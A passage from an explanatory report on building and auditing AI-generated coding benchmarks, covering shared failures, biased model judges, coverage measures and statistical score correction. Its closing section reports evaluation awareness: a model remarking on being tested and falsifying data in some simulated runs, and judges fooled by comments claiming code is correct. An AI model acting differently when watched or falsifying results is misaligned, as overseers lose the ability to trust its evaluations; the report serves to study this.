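In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

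Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake.

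Ron and colleagues also found that voting helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, compared with 131 for groups of three that voted. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. That count is weaker evidence for the value of diversity than it seems, because 10,296 of them include at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that had no failures on their own. Those two programs always outvote the third. Voting doesn't help when two members of a group share the mistake about circles, because the majority answer is then wrong.

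A larger study found shared failures across many problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They counted the tests that two programs both failed and compared this with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests independently, they should share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures on average.

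On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On boundary cases, where tests matter most, the figure was 71.8%, so agreement is a particularly poor guide there. Some of this overlap arises because certain inputs are harder than others, which the calculation does not fully account for. Whatever their cause, shared failures are equally dangerous for a test author who relies on agreement between programs.

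Nogueira and colleagues also had groups of programs vote. Groups of five raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of that possible improvement. The strongest pair of models reached 97%, less than the 98% that one of them, GPT-OSS, achieved alone.

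The team then examined about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed on 16 different combinations of inputs, but most failed because they used the same rule of thumb, which ignored how values were arranged on a grid.

### Model judges of code

AutoCodeGen and AutoBaxBuilder both use a model to judge whether tests are correct. If the model's judgments are influenced by how code looks, it can reject good items and keep bad ones.

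Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six judges on human-written programs in five languages. For each language, they used 200 contest problems, with one correct and one incorrect program for each. The judges saw the problem and the program, but no tests or reference solution. Moon and colleagues then changed the programs in six ways that did not affect what they did:

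- a comment that the code is correct
- a comment that an expert wrote it
- a comment that a beginner wrote it
- comments that describe a different task
- long, random variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

None of the models judged code reliably. Comments about a different task had the largest effect on GPT-4o, which recognised 86.5% of the correct Java programs without them and 59.8% with them. The comment "correct code" led the models to accept too many incorrect programs. With this comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 65.5% of the incorrect Java programs, down from 84.8%. Random variable names also tended to produce more favourable verdicts, although a person would find such code harder to read.

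Adding one unused function to a program had no consistent effect, but adding several made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to accept programs as correct. With eight, it identified 46.7% of the incorrect Python programs, down from 63.5%.

Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to write test cases before judging each program. This reduced the average effect of the six changes from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points on incorrect programs, but by only one point on correct programs. Accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of these effects may be very different in current models.

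A script can remove comments and standardise variable names before a judge evaluates the code. That would eliminate several of these cues, but it would not help the judge detect mistakes that it would also make.

### Restoring independence

The simplest precaution is to hide the program from the model that writes its tests. Starting a new conversation with only the task description does this and takes almost no effort.

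Using a different model helps more than rewording the prompt, for example to ask for an unconventional solution. In Nogueira and colleagues' voting experiment, groups of five gained most from mixing models. They achieved 44% of the possible improvement when they mixed programming languages, compared with 37% when they didn't. Mixing prompts raised the share only from 42% to 44%.

Human work can provide an independent check where a second model may not. Nogueira and colleagues built their own tests with GPT-5-mini, which was not one of the 12 models they evaluated. GPT-5-mini wrote scripts to generate inputs and checked that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules, but the expected outputs came from human-written solutions. The team then measured each suite on three human solutions and improved weak suites by hand, which was rarely necessary. The finished suites averaged about 31 tests per problem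 and covered 96.7% of lines and 94.8% of branches, with a mutation score of 86.1%.

None of these methods fixes an unclear task description, because every author reads the same text. The description itself must be changed. Knight and Leveson revised their specification after an earlier project revealed ambiguities, and when a student's question exposed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. Even so, Ron and colleagues found that an ambiguity about how to measure angles led some of the agents' programs to disagree with the reference.

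Thousands of people have attempted contest problems, so human solutions and mistakes are plentiful, but a newly generated task has neither. Its author can collect wrong programs from several models, though these may fail only on cases that the model that wrote the tests also overlooked. Asking a few programmers to attempt a sample of the tasks would provide more varied mistakes. If the wrong programs are withheld from the test generator, the share that the tests catch is a fairer measure of the test suite than its coverage.

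## Checking which tasks and risks a generated set covers

Even a perfect test suite for `late_fee` provides no information about how safely a model handles passwords. Line coverage, branch coverage and the mutation score measure how thoroughly the tests check a single program. Domain coverage measures how much of a field a whole set of tasks includes:

domain coverage = items on a stated list that the set contains / all items on the list

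A coverage figure means little without the list it is measured against. Suppose a list for the library's website has ten entries, such as fees, receipts and logins, and the generated tasks cover eight of them, so coverage is 80%. If somebody then adds ten entries that no task covers, such as backups, coverage falls to 40% although the tasks are the same.

A risk should count as covered only if at least one test can detect the failure. A login task involves passwords, but its tests may not check how the program stores them, as happened with GPT-5's exploits for BaxBench. Anyone counting login tasks would still have recorded insecure password storage as covered.

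### One set, four results

In *SWE-Journey*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 30 long tasks in which a coding assistant extends an existing project over many requests. To measure coverage, they had a model label the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, grouped the labels into knowledge domains, and had people confirm the groups. The domains include subjects such as database migrations, as well as programming languages and kinds of input. The 30 tasks cover 48 of the 56 domains (86%).

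Those 56 are the domains found in the two benchmarks that supplied the starting points for the new tasks. The full table has seven more, including Java, deep-learning training and healthcare software, which occur only in two other benchmarks. The generated tasks cover none of the seven. The same paper's figures give four different results for the same 30 tasks:

| List | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
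| Domains in the two source benchmarks | 48 of 56 | 86% |
| Domains in any of the four benchmarks | 48 of 63 | 76% |
| Kinds of work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Programming languages or groups of languages | 5 of 8 | 63% |

These percentages also don't show how many tasks cover each domain. About a third of the 48 covered domains occur in only one task, which is too few to measure how well a model does in that domain.

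All the lists can omit a factor that strongly affects scores. In SWE-Journey, a language model played the user in one of four roles. On average, the assistants passed more than 75% of the tests for requested features when the user was a software architect, but fewer than 25% when the user could not code. The non-coder also changed goals midway, so the two roles differed in more than expertise. The tasks were identical across roles, so a version with only expert users would have had the same coverage on all four lists and much higher scores.

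### Where lists come from

People can write a list of task categories from their own knowledge. Brahman and Mahoor (2026) drew the 24 categories of Python programming in *CodeEval*, a hand-made benchmark, from teaching material and their professional experience. Such a list, which includes topics like recursion, reflects what a course teaches, so it may leave out work such as repairing an old project. A list taken from existing benchmarks, like the one for SWE-Journey, cannot include a subject that those benchmarks all omit. AutoCodeBench's 14 categories are broader than those in CodeEval, so a set could cover all 14 and still miss many specific skills.

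For security, the CWE catalogue provides a list of weaknesses that does not depend on any benchmark. AutoBaxBench covers 11 of the hundreds of weakness classes in the catalogue, but many of the others cannot occur in a web backend. Someone has to decide which classes are relevant before using this fraction to judge coverage.

Language features are easier to count, because a parser can find many of them without a model's judgment. *DevBench* varies its tasks by language to include features such as decorators in Python and move semantics in C++. But a program can contain a decorator that is unrelated to what the task tests.

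A script can also count the library functions that a set uses. BigCodeBench, for example, includes 723 function calls from 139 libraries. The libraries' documentation lists so many functions that almost any benchmark will have low coverage. Most of those functions are rarely used, so measuring coverage of the ones programmers call most often is more informative.

### Combinations of factors

A set can include every language and every weakness but still miss some weaknesses in some languages. Suppose a security benchmark has three factors: four languages, five weaknesses and ten kinds of application. There are 4 × 5 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 10 = 110 pairs of values from different factors, and 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 triples.

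Fifty tasks can cover every pair if the evaluator writes one for each of the 50 combinations of weakness and application, and rotates through the languages so that each language appears with every weakness and every application. Fewer than 50 tasks cannot be enough, because each task contains only one weakness-application pair. Each task also contains only one triple, so 50 tasks cover at most a quarter of the 200 triples. If a model writes insecure code only when a file-upload task in Go involves path traversal, this set could easily miss the problem.

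In software testing, a covering array is a set that includes every combination of a given size. Tools such as ACTS and PICT build these arrays automatically (*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2026).

The guarantee depends on how the evaluator divides the domain into factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of models that answer questions about images. If the evaluator treats language and weakness as a single factor with 20 values, covering every pair takes all 200 tasks. Two benchmarks could therefore both cover every pair, even though one has four times as many tasks.

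Coverage also depends on what is counted. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give an example with four tests of a system that has four on/off settings. Only two of the six pairs of settings appear in all four possible states, so coverage is 33% if only complete pairs count. But the tests include 19 of the 24 possible combinations of values across all six pairs, so coverage is 79% if each combination counts.

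Even very large test suites can have gaps of this kind. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 settings. Engineers had designed the tests carefully but had not tried to cover combinations of settings. For 18% of the pairs of settings, at least one combination of values never occurred. Kuhn and colleagues point out that such gaps can remain even when the tests follow every path through the code.

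Some combinations make no sense, such as a database attack on a program without a database. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) broke existing programming problems into elements and had a model recombine them to make training data. Only 35% of the new problems were valid at first, and 43% were valid after the team refined the list of elements. An evaluator has to remove impossible combinations from the denominator of the coverage score, but could then easily raise the score by declaring a difficult combination impossible.

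### Measuring variety without a list

Several measures of variety do not require a list of tasks or risks. Most use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. *CreativeBench* (2026), a set of coding problems, flags any two problem texts with a similarity above 0.85.

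Two texts can contain the same problem in different words. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics questions from different benchmarks, one about the percentage of spools of thread that are blue and the other about the percentage of socks that are red. In code, a library fee with a three-day grace period and a parking charge with a free first hour might need nearly the same function.

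Similarity measures also often flag distinct problems as duplicates, for instance because the problems share a template (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025). *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) therefore uses embeddings only to find suspicious pairs, then has a model judge whether the two tasks are functionally identical. This corrects false alarms but cannot find duplicates the embeddings missed.

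DevBench compared the words in tasks that came from the same prompt. It found an average similarity of only 0.094 and treats this as evidence of high diversity. But the library fee and the parking charge would also share few words, so this figure does not rule out repeated ideas.

A single diversity score can also fail to show how far apart the problems are. Zheng, Cao and colleagues measured the distance from each problem to its nearest neighbour, divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean, and subtracted the result from 1. Their recombined problems scored 84, compared with 73 for an earlier synthetic set. This formula measures how evenly spaced the problems are, so the score would stay the same if every distance shrank to a tenth of its size.

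The Vendi score estimates how many truly different items a set contains:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between all pairs of items, divided by the number of items. They add up to 1. In the simplest case, the items fall into groups, where items in the same group are identical and items in different groups are completely different. Each nonzero λ is then one group's share of the set.

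If a set of 100 tasks covers four unrelated subjects with 25 tasks on each, every λ is 0.25 and the Vendi score is 4. If 97 tasks are on one subject and one is on each of the others, the score is about 1.2. Domain coverage is 100% in both cases, so only the Vendi score reflects the imbalance.

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) applied the Vendi score to programs, using embeddings trained to recognise different algorithms. They had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems. The highest-scoring model averaged 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human solutions, even though the human sets were typically about half as large. Pooling solutions from all 24 models produced less variety than prompting a single model to try different approaches, because the models tended to choose the approach most popular with people. Pooling generators can therefore reduce self-bias without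 adding much variety.

Vendi scores are comparable only when they use the same embeddings. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that the absolute value depends on the embedding model and the similarity function. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that agreement with another score from the same embeddings adds little evidence, because both scores use the same table of similarities. A high score also does not show which subjects are missing. *SynAE* (2026) therefore pairs the Vendi score with a measure of how evenly a set covers chosen attributes. This measure is easier to interpret but again requires a list of what to cover.

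### Features inside a model

Qwen-Scope, from the team behind the Qwen models, measures variety by a model's internal activity as it reads the tasks. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into tens of thousands of features, of which only 50 or 100 are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as text in Chinese. The features that a benchmark activates form its footprint.

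Comparing footprints can reveal overlap between benchmarks before anyone tests a model on them. About 63% of the features activated by GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were also active for the harder MATH benchmark, while only 10% of MATH's features were active for GSM8K. Three code benchmarks, including MBPP, had similar footprints.

The Qwen team also estimated redundancy from how quickly new features stop appearing as tasks are added. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure of redundancy, which is how well small random samples of tasks preserve the ranking of models. This is good evidence that the method can find tasks to drop, but weaker evidence that it can find tasks to add.

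The features come from one model's training, so they may not represent a subject that the model never learned. An active feature shows only that the model detected something in the prompt. A prompt about logins could activate a feature for passwords even if the tests don't check how the program stores passwords.

### Generators that repeat themselves

Asking a generator for more tasks does not reliably increase coverage. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write exam questions in biology and computer science in 200 batches of five, each in a separate conversation. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50 batches. The rate was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas. The model repeated ideas because it had no access to its earlier output.

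These rates depend on the embedding model. With a different one and the same threshold of 0.85, the rate for the same packaging ideas fell from 4% to 0.8%.

Rejecting near-duplicates brought their rate to zero but did not greatly widen the range of ideas the model generated. In one run, the accepted packaging ideas formed nine clusters, compared with 18 when the prompts also listed recent ideas and pointed to neglected categories, among other changes. However, the number of clusters depends on the clustering settings. With a smaller minimum cluster size, plain prompting produced more clusters than the full method.

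Code generators have the same problem. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes generating Python problems for the training data of an open Nvidia model, using prompts as short as "Write a function". The developers had a model give each problem a title of about five to eight words, then used the titles to remove duplicates. A short title leaves out most of the story around a problem, so comparing titles may catch two versions of one idea that comparing the full texts would miss.

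### Estimating what has not appeared yet

When a generator keeps producing new types of task, an evaluator needs to know how much is still to come. The Good-Turing estimate, which researchers first used to estimate the number of unseen species, gives a simple answer:

chance that the next task is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of tasks

Suppose a generator has written 400 tasks, and 48 of them are the only one of their type. The estimated share of further tasks that would be of a new type is then 48/400, or about 12%. If just four tasks were the only one of their type, the estimate would be 1%, and generating more tasks would add few new types.

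The estimate can be far off for a set of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for N tasks:

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N), with probability at least 1 − γ

With 95% probability, the error is at most 26 percentage points for 400 tasks and at most 2.5 points for 40,000. The guarantee holds for any mixture of types, so the error will usually be smaller, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also warns that the basic estimate varies a lot from sample to sample.

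The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the same source. AutoBaxBuilder breaks this assumption by giving GPT-5 the names of existing scenarios to avoid. Removing duplicates breaks it more severely. If a filter leaves only one task of each type, the estimate is 100%. Evaluators should therefore apply the formula to the generator's raw output.

The definition of a type matters just as much. In Lingo and Chhajer's experiment, the model gave at most 1,000 packaging ideas 707 different category labels of its own. At least 414 of those labels must have occurred only once, so the formula would predict that at least 41% of further ideas would be of a new type. This high percentage probably reflects inconsistent labelling more than new kinds of ideas.

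Even an accurate estimate describes only what the generator would still produce, not what the real domain contains. If a generator writes hundreds of tasks in each of ten categories but none about concurrent programs, the estimate is zero because no category occurs only once.

### Steering generation towards the gaps

An evaluator can use coverage to decide what to generate next. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this for document retrieval, where an AI system has to find the passages that answer a question, though its method does not involve code.

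CoverSynth splits a collection of documents into passages, has a model list the concepts in each one, and groups related concepts into clusters. For each cluster, a model identifies which kinds of question are possible, such as those that need one passage or several in sequence. Its schedule then gives priority to documents with few questions so far, sets quotas for the number of steps an answer requires, and discourages phrasing that has become too common. For questions that the documents cannot answer, CoverSynth chooses the type furthest below its target.

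On five collections, CoverSynth left 0% to 18% of the topic clusters without a question, compared with 31% to 59% for existing question sets. But a single question doesn't necessarily test a topic well. On a collection of legal documents, CoverSynth reached every cluster, but only 76% of the documents belonged to a cluster with at least five questions, compared with 99% for the existing set.

The closest counterpart in code is SWE-Journey. Deng and colleagues chose 30 existing tasks as seeds, each time picking the task that covered the most new domains. They took at most three from any project so that popular projects would not displace rare subjects. A model then expanded each seed toward one of the 20 kinds of work, drawn at random. Bug fixing would have made up 61.7% of the draws, so the team capped it at 19.7% before a final adjustment.

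The steering only partly worked, as 70% of the finished tasks still involved bug fixing, compared with 90% in SWE-bench Verified and 53% in SWE-Bench Pro. However, a task could have several labels, and 57% of the tasks added a feature.

High coverage is less informative when the pipeline selects tasks by the same measure. The Qwen team generated safety examples to activate chosen features and kept an example only if it activated its target. The finished set covered 99.74% of the target features. This shows that the generator could produce examples for nearly all of them, but checking the set against an independent list of risks would better test whether it covers the important ones.

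### Wrong labels and one-sided filters

Models usually label the tasks in large generated sets by category, and a few wrong labels can make a missing category look covered. Suppose a set of 100 tasks contains none about encryption, and a model has a 2% chance of wrongly labeling each task as encryption. The chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If a category counts as covered only when it has at least five tasks, the chance of wrongly counting encryption as covered falls to about 5%.

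In SWE-Journey, GLM-5.2 both wrote the detailed tasks and assigned the labels used to measure coverage. If the model is wrong about a subject, it may write a poor task about it and still label the task as a match. Labelling is difficult for people too. When three researchers labelled 3,000 code completions for DevBench, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator can have people check a sample from each category, starting with categories that contain only one or two tasks.

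Filters can remove a whole category of problems that the generator had covered. AutoCodeGen's difficulty filter, for example, removed more problems in Python than in rare languages. CreativeBench drops any problem that GPT-4 solves in all five attempts. If GPT-4 is reliable at, say, reading files, the filter could remove every problem on that subject, and the benchmark would not detect a newer model that had become worse at it.

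Filters for reliability have a similar effect. A pipeline that needs the same output every time will reject many programs that depend on random numbers, the current time or several processes running at once. AutoBaxBench similarly leaves resource exhaustion out of its scores. These decisions are reasonable for individual tests, but they exclude risks that real programs face. Counting the tasks in each category before and after every filter shows where the losses occur.

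### Weighting by real use

A set can cover every category and still give a misleading average if it mixes them in different proportions from ordinary work. DevBench has unusually good data on real use because its developers at Microsoft drew on more than a billion code completions, including whether programmers accepted, rejected or edited them. They kept a task category only if it appeared in at least 5% of the poorly received completions in at least four languages.

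The finished benchmark has 50 tasks for each combination of six languages and six categories, rather than following the proportions in that data. This makes it easier to compare models within a category, but it also means the overall score weights all six categories as if they were equally common.

That choice can change which model ranks first. GPT-5.5 scored 43.5% overall and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.3%. On syntax completion, one of the six categories, GPT-5.5 scored 51.4% and DeepSeek 32.4%. DeepSeek must therefore have averaged about 45.5% on the other five, compared with 41.9% for GPT-5.5. If syntax completion made up only 5% of a company's requests and the other categories were equally common, DeepSeek would lead by about 44.8% to 42.4%.

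Usage data also reflect the product they were collected from. Editor completions are a poor guide to the work people now give to agents, and people may avoid requests they expect a model to fail.

Weighting tasks by use works for estimating how often a model will help, but it can hide rare, serious failures. If 1% of requests involve passwords, a model that handles them all insecurely loses only one percentage point. DevBench's 5% threshold could exclude such a category. An evaluator should report security and privacy results separately, with enough tasks in each risk category to measure the failure rate, even if those tasks are rare in practice.

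## Checking generated scores against human-made evidence

A generated set can contain the right tasks in the right proportions and still give the wrong score, because its tests may accept faulty programs or reject correct ones. An evaluator can measure these errors with a small amount of human-made evidence and often use it to correct the score.

### Rankings, scores and verdicts

A generated test and a human-made one can agree on the order of the models, on their scores, or on the verdict for each response. Suppose four models take both tests:

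| Model | Human-made test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 81% |
| B | 50% | 74% |
| C | 40% | 66% |
| D | 30% | 49% |

Both sets of scores rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, even though every generated score is 19 to 26 points too high. The ordinary correlation, which measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line, is 0.97. Adding another ten points to every generated score would change neither correlation. A company could therefore use the generated test to choose between these models, but not to decide whether model A is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

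Scores can also match when the verdicts on individual programs differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same pass@1 with AutoBaxBuilder's tests as with the experts' tests, although across all models the two sets gave different verdicts on about a fifth of the programs.

If a generated set is too easy, even the ranking of models may be wrong, because chance determines much of the order when scores are close. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that the tested models all had similar scores, and their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.753 with the ranking on the human-made benchmark. The questions may have been easy partly because some generators write long, detailed questions, which models find easier to answer. Better generation can improve agreement with human-made benchmarks, as the remedies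 in SILENCER did.

### One task, two kinds of data

In *MIMDE*, Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) built two datasets for the same task, one human-made and one generated, and ran 20 models on both. The models had to list the distinct points people made across many free-text survey answers, then mark which answers contained each point.

For the human-made set, more than 1,000 people answered five questions, such as whether the UK should change its voting age. Three annotators labelled each answer, and a point counted if at least two of them found it. For the generated set, GPT-4 and other models wrote the answers. Each prompt specified one to three points to include, and those points were used as the correct labels.

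On the first half of the task, the shares of points that the models found in the human and generated answers had a correlation of 0.71. Every model found a larger share in the generated answers, but the gap varied enough, from 10 to 28 percentage points, to reverse some comparisons between models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo found fewer points than Phi-3-medium in the human answers (56% against 61%) but more in the generated ones (81% against 74%).

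On the second half, matching points to individual answers, the correlation was only 0.13, which is not statistically significant. GPT-4 found 46% of the matches in the human set, more than any other model, but only 21% in the generated set.

The answer key may explain much of this. A generator told to include three points may leave one out or express it unclearly, but the key still lists all three, so a model that correctly finds two loses credit. Francis and colleagues recommend checking that each generated answer contains the intended points. They could have afforded some checking, since the generated set cost about £443 and the human one about £7,772.

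The lesson about answer keys applies to both survey answers and programs, although the two are very different. A generated set can substitute well for human data on one part of a task and poorly on another.

### Agreement on code

In *League of LLMs* (2025), models evaluated one another without a fixed benchmark or human scores. The resulting programming ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval. HumanEval's problems have leaked widely, so the lower correlation may partly reflect errors in HumanEval's ranking rather than in the models' ranking. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so neither figure shows whether the scores themselves are accurate.

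Checking individual verdicts is more demanding. *ProjDevBench* (2026) tests agents that build whole software projects, and uses a language model to decide whether each project breaks an explicit requirement. Several people reviewed the same projects, and the model agreed with their majority view 85.2% of the time.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

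Chance agreement is how often the model and the people would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. ProjDevBench reports a kappa of 0.710, which implies a chance agreement of about 49%. This kappa means the model achieved 71% of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa does not show whether the errors cancel out. If all the wrong verdicts were violations the model missed, the measured violation rate would be almost 15 percentage points too low. If half were missed violations and half were false alarms, the rate would be correct.

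Model judges often err in one direction. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that the judges it tested generally overestimated the correctness of model-written code. GPT-4 was slightly more generous to its own code than to other models', but GPT-3.5 overrated its own code by 0.13 points on average, slightly less than the 0.14 for CodeLlama 7B's code.

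The accuracy of a judge can also vary by programming language. *DevBench* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how relevant and helpful each code completion was, and three people rated a sample of 450. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating was 0.81 overall, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. The model and the people disagreed by a large margin in 11% of cases. Some of this disagreement may reflect human inconsistency, since the reliability of the human ratings was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

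### Correcting a score with an audit

Once an evaluator has human verdicts on a random sample, they can correct the automatic score as well as measure its error. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies it to evaluation. In its simplest form:

corrected score = automatic pass rate on all items + average of (human verdict − automatic verdict) on the audited items

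A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 generated tasks and the automatic tests pass 400 of its programs, or 40%. A programmer then audits 100 of the programs, chosen at random:

| | Human pass | Human fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pass | 33 | 9 | 42 |
| Automatic fail | 2 | 56 | 58 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The nine false passes might include a `late_fee` function that charges for the third day, and the two false failures might be programs that implement a different interpretation of the description from the reference solution. The average difference is (2 − 9)/100, or −7 percentage points, which lowers the score from 40% to a corrected 33%.

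The audited sample alone gives a score of 35%. By chance, the sample contained a slightly higher share of automatic passes than the full set (42% compared with 40%). The method adjusts for this difference, so the corrected score is lower.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. Each of the 11 disagreements has a squared difference of 1, so:

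variance of the differences = 11/100 − (−0.07)² = 0.105

standard error = √(0.105/100 + 0.40 × 0.60/1,000) = 0.036

The first term under the square root comes from the audit and the second from the automatic score. The formula treats the audited programs as separate from the 1,000. Here they are among the 1,000, so the standard error is slightly smaller, at about 3.4 points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
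|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic verdicts alone | 40% | 1.5 points | 37% to 43% |
| Human sample alone | 35% | 4.8 points | 26% to 44% |
| Corrected score | 33% | 3.6 points | 26% to 40% |

The automatic score has the narrowest interval, but it doesn't account for errors in the automatic verdicts. The programmer would have to audit about 176 programs to get a standard error of 3.6 points from human verdicts alone, so the automatic verdicts save about 76 audits.

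Simply replacing the 100 automatic verdicts with the human ones would barely help, because the other 900 verdicts would keep their errors. The total would fall from 400 passes to 393, a score of 39.3%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in model training, where treating synthetic and real labels as interchangeable leaves an error that more synthetic data cannot remove. Prediction-powered inference instead uses the real labels to estimate that error.

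### How much to rely on the automatic verdicts

The simple correction can make an estimate less precise if the automatic verdicts are poor. For example, if the audit had found 15 false passes and 15 false failures, the average correction would be zero, but the standard error would be about 5.7 points, compared with 4.8 from the human sample alone.

A more general version reduces the influence of the automatic verdicts by a factor λ:

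corrected score = λ × automatic pass rate + average of (human verdict − λ × automatic verdict)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses the human sample alone, and when λ is 1, it is the simple correction. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased (right on average over repeated samples), even if the automatic verdicts are biased. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* also notes that a suitable λ guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the human sample alone. In the original example, the best λ is about 0.7, which gives a score of 33.6% with a standard error of 3.2 points.

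Auditing more programs improves precision much more than generating more tasks. With the simple correction, generating 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error from 3.6 points to 3.3, while auditing 200 programs instead of 100 would lower it from 3.6 to 2.8.

### What the audit has to get right

The correction works only if the audited sample is random. An audit may cover only the failures, which are often easier to investigate, as in one check of AutoCodeBench by Chou and colleagues. In the example, such an audit would find that about 3% of the rejected programs were false failures, but it would miss all the false passes. The "corrected" score would then rise to about 42%, further from the best estimate of 33%.

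An evaluator can still audit some kinds of response more heavily, as long as each audited response is weighted by the number of responses it represents. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Fisch and colleagues that divides the items into groups for this purpose. Grouping helps when errors are concentrated in, say, one programming language.

The human verdicts also have to be right. Annotators who see a model's verdict first, as those for AutoCodeBench did, may repeat its mistakes. Hiding the model's verdict prevents this, and having two people judge each response shows how often they disagree. Some disagreement is hard to avoid. In the survey study, all three annotators chose exactly the same points for only 23% of the answers.

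A correction for one model may not suit another. Suppose two models both have an automatic score of 40%, but the first score is seven points too high and the second is accurate. Subtracting seven points from both would hide the real difference between the models, so each model needs its own audit. In its review of earlier software engineering research, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that verdicts depend on the choice of judge, the prompt and the form of the task, so changing the judge also requires a new audit.

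The standard error formula assumes that the audited items are independent. In AutoBaxBench, each scenario has 14 tasks, so a single faulty exploit can cause errors in all 14. An audit of 100 programs from 40 scenarios therefore provides less information than an audit of 100 unrelated programs. The evaluator should choose scenarios at random and calculate the standard error from the differences between scenarios.

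Even a perfect audit corrects only the verdicts, not the choice of tasks. The 33% estimates the score people would give the model on these 1,000 tasks and others from the same generator. If every task is a short, self-contained function, that score could be a poor predictor of how well the model repairs an old codebase.

To check the choice of tasks, an evaluator needs a separate sample of real work, which may need to be larger than expected. Suppose the model solves 12 of 50 real tasks, or 24%. That is nine points below 33%, but the gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it could easily be due to chance. A few hundred real tasks would give a much clearer answer.

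### Whether models recognise tests

A test with representative tasks and correct verdicts can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts.

A broader term is metagaming, which in tabletop games means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI uses it for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. For example, a model repairing a program might consider what a grader would reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, suggests treating tests that involve metagaming much like contaminated ones. In both cases, the score may partly reflect what the model knows about the test.

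Model outputs now often include remarks about being tested. The evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the very high setting. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given its awareness of being tested and the short time available for testing.

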